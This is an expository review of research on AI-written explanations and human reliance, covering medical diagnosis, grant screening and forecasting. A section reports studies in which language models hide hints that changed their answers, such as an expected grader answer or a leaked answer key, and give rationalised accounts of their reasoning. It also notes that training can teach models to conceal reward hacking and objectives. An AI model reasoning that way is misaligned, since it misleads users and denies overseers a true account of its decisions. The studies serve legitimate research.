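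### Why reasons helped one group of doctors more than another

Chance may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The effect of written reasons on the primary care physicians could be anywhere from −20.7 to 4.4 points, and the effect of step-by-step reasons on the radiologists could be from 0.3 to 14.2 points. A true benefit of two or three points would be consistent with both results.

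The difference, if real, most likely comes from how much each group knew about the cases. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, and in the eight comparable cases they were right 78% of the time without any AI. The primary care physicians were working outside theirs, from a photograph, without the patient's history or a chance to examine the skin. The labels "expert" and "non-expert" are therefore misleading here. The important factor should be whether a person knows enough about the particular case to notice that a reason is wrong. Even that may not be enough, since the skilled but unsure students in Wuhan seem to have been hurt the most when the AI gave reasons for wrong advice.

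The radiology explanations were also easier to check, because each case came with a written history that a reader could compare with each step of the argument. The skin explanations were a few bullet points about what a photograph showed, and a reader who could not judge whether a border was irregular had no other way to check them. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 wrote its explanation along with its own diagnosis, whereas in the skin study it explained another model's diagnosis. That may have made the radiology explanations more coherent, but it does not guarantee that they reflected how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses.

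Comparing the two experiments cannot separate these possibilities, because the doctors, diseases, format and AI all differed. Researchers could separate them by giving specialists and non-specialists the same cases and explanations, then counting how often each group adopts the AI's wrong diagnoses.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people judge reasons poorly once they have seen the AI's answer, one remedy is to make them think before they see it. Doctors already use checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to rule out an alternative. These are *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such functions reduce overreliance on AI.

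Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that tasted similar but had less. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Some people worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. The researchers tried three ways of forcing the rest to think. One group had to choose before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their choice, a second had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

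The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which can improve just because explanations are present.

People who work out their own answer before seeing the AI's can also compare the two with little extra effort, and if the answers differ, they have a reason to suspect an error. But deciding first does not make working out an answer any easier, and people have to do it before they find out whether they needed to.

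People overrelied on the AI least when they used the designs they found most difficult and liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking users what they preferred would therefore tend to pick one that let more errors through. These designs also helped people with a high need for cognition more than others, so they might help least with the employees who are least inclined to check the AI's answers.

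A gentler alternative is to give people part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. These results do not support withholding information. They are more consistent with the maze experiments, since people can check a complete path or correction, and removing part of it gives them more work. Partial explanations might still be worthwhile where the full version is persuasive but hard to check, as with the moles, but these experiments did not test that.

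In the skin study, half of the participants judged each photograph alone before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer after it disappeared. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. Among lay people, seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written reasons.

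Xu and colleagues' evidence for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first is much weaker than they claim when they call it clear. They divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points is a difference of about four people. The measure also does not separate deference from ordinary mistakes.

There is also a case for showing advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both views could be right, because people who have committed to an answer are harder to persuade, which protects them from wrong advice but also makes them reject right advice. Resisting advice is mostly a disadvantage for a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time and has an AI that is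 right 79% of the time, but it could prevent a serious error by a radiologist who would have got the case right alone.

A persuasive reason can still sway people who have committed to an answer, as the experiment in Wuhan showed. Zewe describes a variation that might work better, in which the doctor gives a diagnosis first and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. This would broaden the doctor's search instead of supporting one answer, but the radiologists' trouble with the list of five suggests that developers should test it before relying on it.

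If long use of AI erodes doctors' skills, deciding before they see the software's answer could also keep them in practice. But this works only if they think seriously about their first answer. Our emergency doctor, with patients waiting, could type "pneumonia" for every cough to get to the software's answer sooner. A doctor who has to fill in the same box on every shift has much more reason to take such shortcuts than Buçinca and colleagues' participants, who took part in a single session.

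## Screening of health innovations with written AI reasons

Many decisions, such as which job applicant to interview or which project to fund, have no factually correct answer, unlike whether the emergency doctor's patient has pneumonia. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied one such decision with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. Its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge received 531 submissions. MIT Solve's staff normally screen out about half of all submissions before outside judges see the rest.

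The researchers picked 48 submissions at random and had 228 people screen them, which produced 3,002 decisions to pass or reject. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 alone, or the recommendation with written reasons. Screeners could read the full submission in all three.

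MIT Solve requires a submission to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge question, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Its screeners regard the first and last of these five criteria as subjective and the others as objective. GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, writing about 200 words on it and then estimating the percentage likelihood that the submission met it. Anything below 75% counted as a failure. The researchers chose that cut-off because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the submissions, and with it GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48. GPT-4 would therefore have recommended rejecting a submission it rated 70% likely to be good enough, partly because of a target unrelated to the submission's merits.

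Screeners had a timer set to two and a half minutes for each submission. Reading five sets of reasons at 200 words each would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, not counting the submission. People who saw reasons took no longer to decide than people who didn't, so any time they spent on the reasons left less for the submission.

### Objective and subjective rejections

Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission when they had AI advice than when they did not. The increase was 6.5 points when they saw only the AI's recommendation and 11.5 points when they also saw its reasons. The table shows how often screeners made the same decision as GPT-4. Those in the first column could not see its advice, so any agreement there was reached independently.

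| Agreement with GPT-4 | No AI | Recommendation alone | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 rejected on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a submission on subjective criteria. In those cases, people followed advice with reasons 12 points more often than advice without them (p = 0.006). As with the medical students in Wuhan, the recommendation had a larger effect than the reasons, raising agreement by 20 points even without them.

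The most likely explanation is that screeners had no fact to check a subjective reason against. If GPT-4 rejects a device because it exists only as a sketch, the screener can look for a prototype in the submission. But if GPT-4 rejects it because the plan for reaching more patients is unconvincing, nothing in the submission could prove this wrong, because almost every early project has an uncertain future. The screener has only their own impression to weigh against a fluent paragraph. In the formula for when people check, *d*, the chance that a check would find an error, is then close to zero, so checking isn't worth even a little effort.

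It is also possible that the reasons changed people's minds by identifying real weaknesses rather than by misleading them. People without AI passed 76% of the submissions that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, and screeners said in interviews that they often gave submissions the benefit of the doubt. The comparison between criteria is weaker than the comparison between conditions, because the researchers could not assign submissions to fail on one kind of criterion or the other. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 rejected about 17 submissions on subjective criteria and 11 on objective ones, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people already followed 82% of unexplained objective rejections, so reasons had less room to raise agreement.

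Lane and colleagues found no significant difference between MIT Solve's affiliates and the other screeners in how AI affected their rejections. That may be because even screeners with long experience have no fact that shows whether a project is "good enough".

### Mouse clicks and overrides

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks in three of the four sessions as a sign of how deeply people engaged with each submission. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on objective criteria and gave reasons, they found that people who clicked more were more likely to override it. The odds of passing the submission rose by 33% each time clicks increased by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on the natural log scale). The researchers take this as early evidence that engaged readers scrutinise the AI's reasons.

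The 33% comes from an interaction term, which compares the link between clicks and passing when people saw reasons with the same link when they had no AI. Over all submissions, people who clicked more were *less* likely to pass a submission, with odds 18% lower for the same increase in clicks. The two effects could largely cancel out, so people who clicked more on submissions with explained objective rejections may have overridden the AI about as often as anyone else.

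The pattern was different for subjective rejections. When people saw only the recommendation, more clicking went with more agreement, again compared with having no AI. Lane and colleagues suggest that people searched the submission to find out why GPT-4 had rejected it, and that written reasons made the search seem unnecessary. This is plausible, and would mean that the reasons replaced some of the screeners' own investigation. But people chose how much to click, and may have clicked more on submissions they already doubted. Clicks are also a poor measure of thought, since people can read a page closely without clicking.

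### How the result changed between versions

Agreeing with an AI is a problem only if the AI is wrong, and the three versions of the study differ on whether people who saw reasons made good decisions. In a supplementary analysis in the first version, people who saw only the recommendation picked better submissions, as rated by external judges, than people who had no AI or people who also saw reasons. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues reported that people made better decisions with either form of AI advice than without AI, and that adding reasons to the recommendation did not improve decisions further.

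The latest version, which reached the trade press in August 2026, is less favourable to reasons. It scores the decisions against the views of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Recommendations alone brought screeners closer to the experts, and adding reasons removed the improvement. People who saw reasons let through fewer submissions that the experts would have rejected, but they rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, adds that reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against a wrong recommendation. (Both articles call the 228 screeners experienced, although two-thirds were students or recent graduates.)

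The numbers of people and submissions and the main rates of agreement are the same in all the versions. The difference therefore probably comes from how the researchers measured and analysed quality rather than from new data. None of the versions found that reasons improved quality over the recommendation alone, so that finding is fairly secure for this experiment. It is much less certain whether people given reasons did better than people without AI, because the answer changed between 2025 and 2026.

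A panel of four experts is a reasonable benchmark, but its verdict is still a judgement, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have improved anyone's health. The result also depends on how strict the panel is. Screeners passed 68% of submissions without AI, 62% with the recommendation alone and 57% with reasons. If a lenient panel would pass 65 out of 100 submissions, screeners with reasons must wrongly reject at least 8. If a strict panel would pass only 45, screeners must wrongly pass at least 23 without AI and at least 12 with reasons. Reasons could look harmful against the lenient panel and helpful against the strict one just because they make people reject more.

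Still, wrongly rejecting a submission is probably the worse mistake at this stage, because it removes a strong entry from the competition, whereas passing a weak one takes up some of an outside judge's time. MIT Solve normally guards against wrongful rejections by having two people screen each submission separately and discuss it only if they disagree. This safeguard works less well if both people read the same AI reasons. For the submissions that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, the agreement rates imply that two people would both vote to reject about 6% of the time without AI, 19% with the recommendation alone and 31% with reasons. These figures are rough because the calculation treats all such submissions as equally easy to reject.

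Okoone reports that the researchers propose testing systems that give reasons both for and against a submission. That would give screeners something to compare the AI's argument with when the submission contains no decisive fact. But if the reasons on both sides were equally fluent, screeners might fall back on their first impression, which may or may not be an improvement.

### Predicting incomes and exam results

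*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an online study in which 320 people read short profiles of real individuals. Half of the participants predicted whether a person in an old census earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a student had passed a class. Both questions had factual answers in the records, but participants had no way to check them and could not work them out for certain from someone's age, education or study time.

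Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The other three groups also saw a reason for each prediction, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which GPT-4o wrote after stating the prediction. To discourage skipping, the text appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it had finished. Each person made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

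Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive reasons would make people follow the AI more often and be right less often. Neither prediction held up well. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral reasons, written as an ordinary, even-toned paragraph, than with none, and perhaps somewhat more often with persuasive ones (p < 0.09). The increase tapered off with the extremely persuasive reasons, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

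More reliance on an AI that is right 70% of the time would normally raise accuracy. An analysis the researchers had not planned suggests why it did not: much of the added reliance came from trials where the prediction was wrong. With two possible answers, accuracy stays level only if people accept one more wrong prediction for every extra right one. If accuracy really did not change, about half of the extra predictions people accepted because of the reasons were wrong, compared with about 30% of all predictions. Reasons would then have made people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones, which goes further than the results from Wuhan. However, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy.

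About 30% of people shown only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those also given neutral reasons, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups. These differences were not statistically significant.

Another set of experiments produced a striking result of this kind that soon weakened. As SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts, Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues found that people recovered from 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right. The first version of their paper described a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they posted a revision with a new title, and the differences between the four kinds of support now fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works best for every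 task.

In the income and exam experiment, GPT-4o wrote reasons for its honest predictions, unlike in studies where researchers have a model write deceptive reasons. Marusich and colleagues also gave the same prompts to newer models, whose reasons were similar enough to GPT-4o's that the researchers do not expect a very different pattern of results.

### Energy forecasts with altered data

An accurate explanation of how a system reached its output can still give false reassurance if the system started from bad data. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A statistical model made the forecasts, SHAP calculated how much each factor had contributed, and a language model turned the results into a short narrative. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in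 for people, so the results show what can go wrong when one AI reviews another's explanation but only suggest how human readers might respond.

In four tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was, the narratives did not significantly improve the models' accuracy. In one of these experiments, the researchers swapped narratives between weeks, so that each described a different forecast from the one shown. This was a version of the photocopier test, which used empty reasons. On a five-point scale, the models' average confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with a swapped one. The increase with swapped narratives, however, narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy was about the same in all three conditions.

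For the last task, the researchers altered the household's past electricity use, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, so the forecasts were based on false figures. The narratives described those figures and their effects correctly but presented them as normal, even though a language model should have learned that people use more energy for heating in winter. The reviewing models labelled 30% of the altered forecasts unreliable when they had no narrative, but only 15% when they had one.

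With narratives, the models became more willing to call any forecast reliable, which is harmless when the data are sound but dangerous when they are not. They do not seem to have become worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. They also called fewer sound forecasts unreliable, 1.7% with narratives compared with 5% without. Their ability to separate the two kinds, measured with signal detection theory, was 1.09 with narratives and 1.12 without.

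Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking separately whether the data fall outside the range the forecasting model learned from, and showing any warning before the narrative. If the figure for last January's electricity use were far below every other January's, a reader could easily check it, however sensible the paragraph beneath it sounded.

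## Language models that give reasons they did not use

The energy narratives at least described correctly how the forecasting model had reached its figures. When a language model explains its own answer, it may be wrong even about how it reached that answer. It writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that those reasons produced the answer.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something that should not affect the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else changed. The researchers then look for the hint in the model's chain of thought.

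Suppose a question describes a patient with a fever, a cough and swollen ankles, and the model picks heart failure from four diagnoses. The researchers then add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is pneumonia. The model now picks pneumonia, and its chain of thought explains that a fever and a cough point to an infection. A doctor might well find this convincing, but the patient had the same symptoms when the model picked heart failure. The professor's opinion changed the answer, and a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. This explanation works like a post-hoc rationalisation, even though it comes before the answer.

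If the model switched its answer on 30 of 100 questions, and its chain of thought acknowledged the hint on 21 of them, the disclosure rate would be 70%. The other 70 questions would provide no evidence about faithfulness, because the hint did not change the answer.

### How often models disclose a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with and without hints. The table covers the 10,276 cases in which a hint in words switched a model's answer. A sixth kind of hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, switched too few answers to be worth comparing.

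| Hint | Switched answers | Disclosed, strict method | Disclosed, looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

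The disclosure rate under the strict method averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. Under the looser method, a phrase such as "the professor believes" counted as disclosure. Under the stricter one, another language model judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. So the chain of thought nearly always mentioned the professor, but it used the professor's view as a reason for the answer only about half the time. In the other cases, a reader could easily think the model had worked through the question independently and happened to agree with the professor.

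Some of the switches may have been coincidences, with no influence to disclose. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list switched 186 of 5,976 answers. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row would have happened anyway, the true disclosure rate for that row would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

People who use these models often skip the working, which can run to thousands of words, and read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the working and the answer separately for words connected with each hint. The words appeared only in the working in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The 55.4% is probably too high, because the search included common words such as "consistent" and "source", which long working is likely to contain by chance. Still, only about a third of the answers contained any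 sign of the hint that had changed them, and none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the foundational demonstration of this problem in 2023. Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then often picked B even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

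Researchers at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using the six kinds of hint that Young later adapted. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. According to Young, the unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their chains of thought disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

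Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed. The higher rates from 2026 are therefore not evidence that models have become more faithful.

Hints like these may also be unusually easy to disclose, because they are separate pieces of text in the question. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models disclosed such hints 59% of the time and other models only 7%. But when the paper compared the two kinds of model on loan applications, each had three biases that its chain of thought hardly ever mentioned, including one that favoured minority applicants. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that a loan officer who read a language model's own reasons might never learn that race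 or gender had affected the decision. The explanations in Chan's loan experiment could list both because Chan had calculated their effect with SHAP.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer. They replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, so in those cases the text had helped to produce the answer even though it left out the hint.

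They also found that one small model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of attempts would do so at least once in 16 about 89% of the time, and a reader normally sees only one attempt. Barez and colleagues also expect an explanation to include only the important causes, not every internal step, and a hint that changed the answer is surely an important cause. Whatever researchers call it, an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor can mislead a doctor as badly as a false one.

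### Predicting a model's next answer

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow a misleading hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. If age was a deciding factor in a model's diagnosis of heart disease, its explanation should lead the observer to expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

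The observers were five other language models. Each saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second question that differed in one or two details. They did this with and without the model's explanation. The score is the share of the observers' mistakes that the explanation removed:

**score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

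Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored each model by the share of observers' mistakes that its explanations removed. If observers were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the score would be 30%, because the explanation would remove 9 of every 30 mistakes. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were informative on average.

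The researchers tested whether the explanations drew on information available only to the model itself by replacing them with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families of models. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. That seems right, but the advantage is small, because explanations from unrelated models, which could only infer the original model's reasoning, still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

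For 5% to 15% of explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was reasonable, but GPT-5.2 could not have followed it in both cases.

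Such explanations seem to help people less than they helped the observer models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though part of that increase could come from seeing each question a second time. One participant predicted an answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and switched to the wrong prediction.

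### How a model added 36 and 59

Both kinds of test infer a model's reasons from its behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers look at the calculations inside it. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answer when it added 36 and 59. Some features carried out addition, while others worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

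In the same study, researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation ending in 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. Other researchers have found models that calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step without mentioning a correction.

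Barez and colleagues think the way language models work makes such mismatches likely. A model processes information along many routes at once, but its explanation has to present a single sequence of steps. For instance, it might find the square root of 144 by recalling a memorised fact and doing a calculation at the same time. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought may then leave the answer unchanged, because the model can still reach 12 by another route. Much of the evidence comes from smaller models, so this account is plausible but not established for larger ones.

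On harder problems, the written steps may be necessary, because a model that cannot find an answer in one go has to write down intermediate results and build on them. The chain of thought is then part of the calculation. Explanations would therefore be least reliable for easy questions, which the model could have answered without them. If the same is true in medicine, our emergency doctor should be most suspicious of the software's explanation of how it recognised a routine case of pneumonia.

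### People who misreport their reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people, too, often explain their own decisions plausibly but inaccurately, because they are unaware of what influenced them. Barez and colleagues give the example of someone who lists logical reasons for choosing a product when subtle cues in the surroundings had swayed them. As in the hint tests, the stated reasons fit the choice so well that nobody could find the real cause by reading them. Finding it takes an experiment that changes only the suspected cause.

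Nisbett and Wilson argued that people did not know what had influenced them. The parallel is weaker in many of Young's cases, where the model mentioned the hint in its working but not in its answer.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons to demand faithful explanations from AI even though people are unreliable at explaining themselves. First, other people can check a human expert's account against documents and other direct evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought without checking it this way. Second, training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its chain of thought, which does not normally happen to people. Third, researchers can examine a model's internals in ways that would be wrong to impose on a person.

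The first reply is mostly a complaint about how people use AI, since they could check its reasons against documents too. The second underestimates people's ability to learn to hide a motive when honesty would lose them money or status. The third is the most convincing, but it shows that faithfulness is a feasible goal for AI, not that every user needs it.

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately built a system that rationalised, because people do so too. It explained the moves of a program playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and used their remarks to write rules for generating similar sentences. They then trained a neural network to translate a position and a move into a suitable sentence, without giving it any information about how the program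 had chosen the move. The sentence suited the situation 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map.

In a second experiment, 53 people imagined that they depended on robots to fetch their food, and watched videos of three robots making identical moves. One robot gave human-sounding reasons, in the style of the rationalisations. Another only announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers from its calculations. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons. One participant wrote that its comments showed "what it's doing and why", but the comments could show only what a human player might have been thinking.

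Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that rationalisations are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow, and that more accurate explanations could supplement them where necessary. However, their experiment measured satisfaction, and participants did not have to decide whether to overrule a robot. Satisfaction was a poor guide to usefulness in a study where people learned about Social Security from an AI agent.

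### Checking an answer and finding its cause

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the case against post-hoc explanations before replying to it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model completely would be the model, and nobody would need both. Other critics call them "fool's gold" because they give doctors a false sense of understanding. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained AI models, which had learned nothing to explain.

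Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without exactly matching how the AI reached its output. They note that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and that patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons do not match how they reached a diagnosis. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw highlighted images than when they saw only the AI's output. With highlights, the radiologists more often followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

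This is good evidence that an approximate explanation can help an expert, but it does not necessarily apply to written reasons from a language model. A highlighting program calculates its highlights from the model it explains, whereas a language model can write a fluent reason unconnected to how it reached its answer. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of approximate explanations in scientific research but deliberately excludes models that generate text.

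Oh also distinguishes understanding a model from understanding what it predicts, which helps explain why critics and defenders often argue about different questions. A doctor may want to know whether the patient has pneumonia or why the software predicted it. Fok and Weld's argument still holds for the first question, since a reason that lets the doctor confirm the diagnosis is useful wherever it came from. The model that added 36 and 59 gave a false account of its method, but anyone who follows the method it described will find that 95 is right. The account is much less useful for the second question. Someone who wanted to know whether the model could add much longer numbers would wrongly conclude from it that the model uses a method that never fails, when it had partly relied on shortcuts that might fail.

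The second question can affect the answer to the first. Suppose our doctor's patient has either pneumonia or heart failure, and both are equally likely at first. A nurse who is right 70% of the time has written "probably pneumonia" in the notes. The software, which is right 80% of the time when it works independently, also diagnoses pneumonia and cites the fever and the cough. If it reached this diagnosis independently, the two diagnoses together make pneumonia 90% likely. If it followed the nurse's note, as the models followed the professor, pneumonia is still only 70% likely, and the risk of heart failure is three times what the doctor thinks. Checking the symptoms would not reveal the mistake, because both are real, but a faithful explanation would have revealed it by mentioning the note.

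Many researchers build AI systems as if a chain of thought were a true account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and found that 21.7% relied on it in this way. The share was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35 of those. The overall figure may be too high. A person who independently classified 100 of the papers disagreed with GPT-4o about 10 that it had counted as relying on the technique, and GPT-4o would count only about 22 in a typical sample of that size.

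Sometimes people need to know what caused a decision. A bank, for example, cannot find out whether its software discriminates by checking that the stated reasons for a refusal, such as a short credit history, are true. The applicant may really have a short credit history, and the software may still have approved applicants of a different race with the same history. The bank can run its own version of the hint test by changing the applicant's race, leaving everything else the same, and asking again. Over thousands of applications, this would reveal a bias whether or not the software's reasons mentioned race.

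## News headlines judged with honest and deceptive explanations

Language models can give misleading reasons without anyone intending it, but people can also ask them to argue for something false. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more a false verdict sways people when it comes with such an argument. The 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), giving 11,780 judgements in total. They saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could then change their rating.

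Some people saw only a label, such as "This is false". Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had completed "This is false because" or "This is true because". The researchers picked the more relevant and less repetitive reasons, so these were better than what GPT-3 typically wrote. The labels were right for some headlines and wrong for others. Reasons for right labels counted as honest and reasons for wrong ones as deceptive. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance. Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements.

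The table shows people's average belief after they saw the AI's verdict, worked out from the published statistical model.

| Average belief (1 to 5) | Right label | Right label and reason | Wrong label | Wrong label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |

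When the AI labeled headlines wrongly instead of correctly, people believed true headlines 1.01 points less and false ones 0.71 points more. Adding a deceptive explanation lowered belief in true headlines by another 0.25 points and raised belief in false ones by the same amount. (The paper reports falls of 1.72 and 0.72 for true headlines, but those are interaction terms, which are only part of the calculation.) As with the medical students in Wuhan, the AI's labels misled people more than its explanations did. Adding the deceptive explanations was still enough to make people find false headlines slightly more believable than true ones.

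Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive reasons are more persuasive than honest ones, because they moved people's ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points further. They had not originally planned this comparison, and it is biased against honest reasons. Ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after deceptive reasons than before any feedback, and ended near the middle of the scale. People must therefore have leaned towards the truth at the start, which left them less room to move when an honest reason supported their view.

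### Premises that readers cannot check from memory

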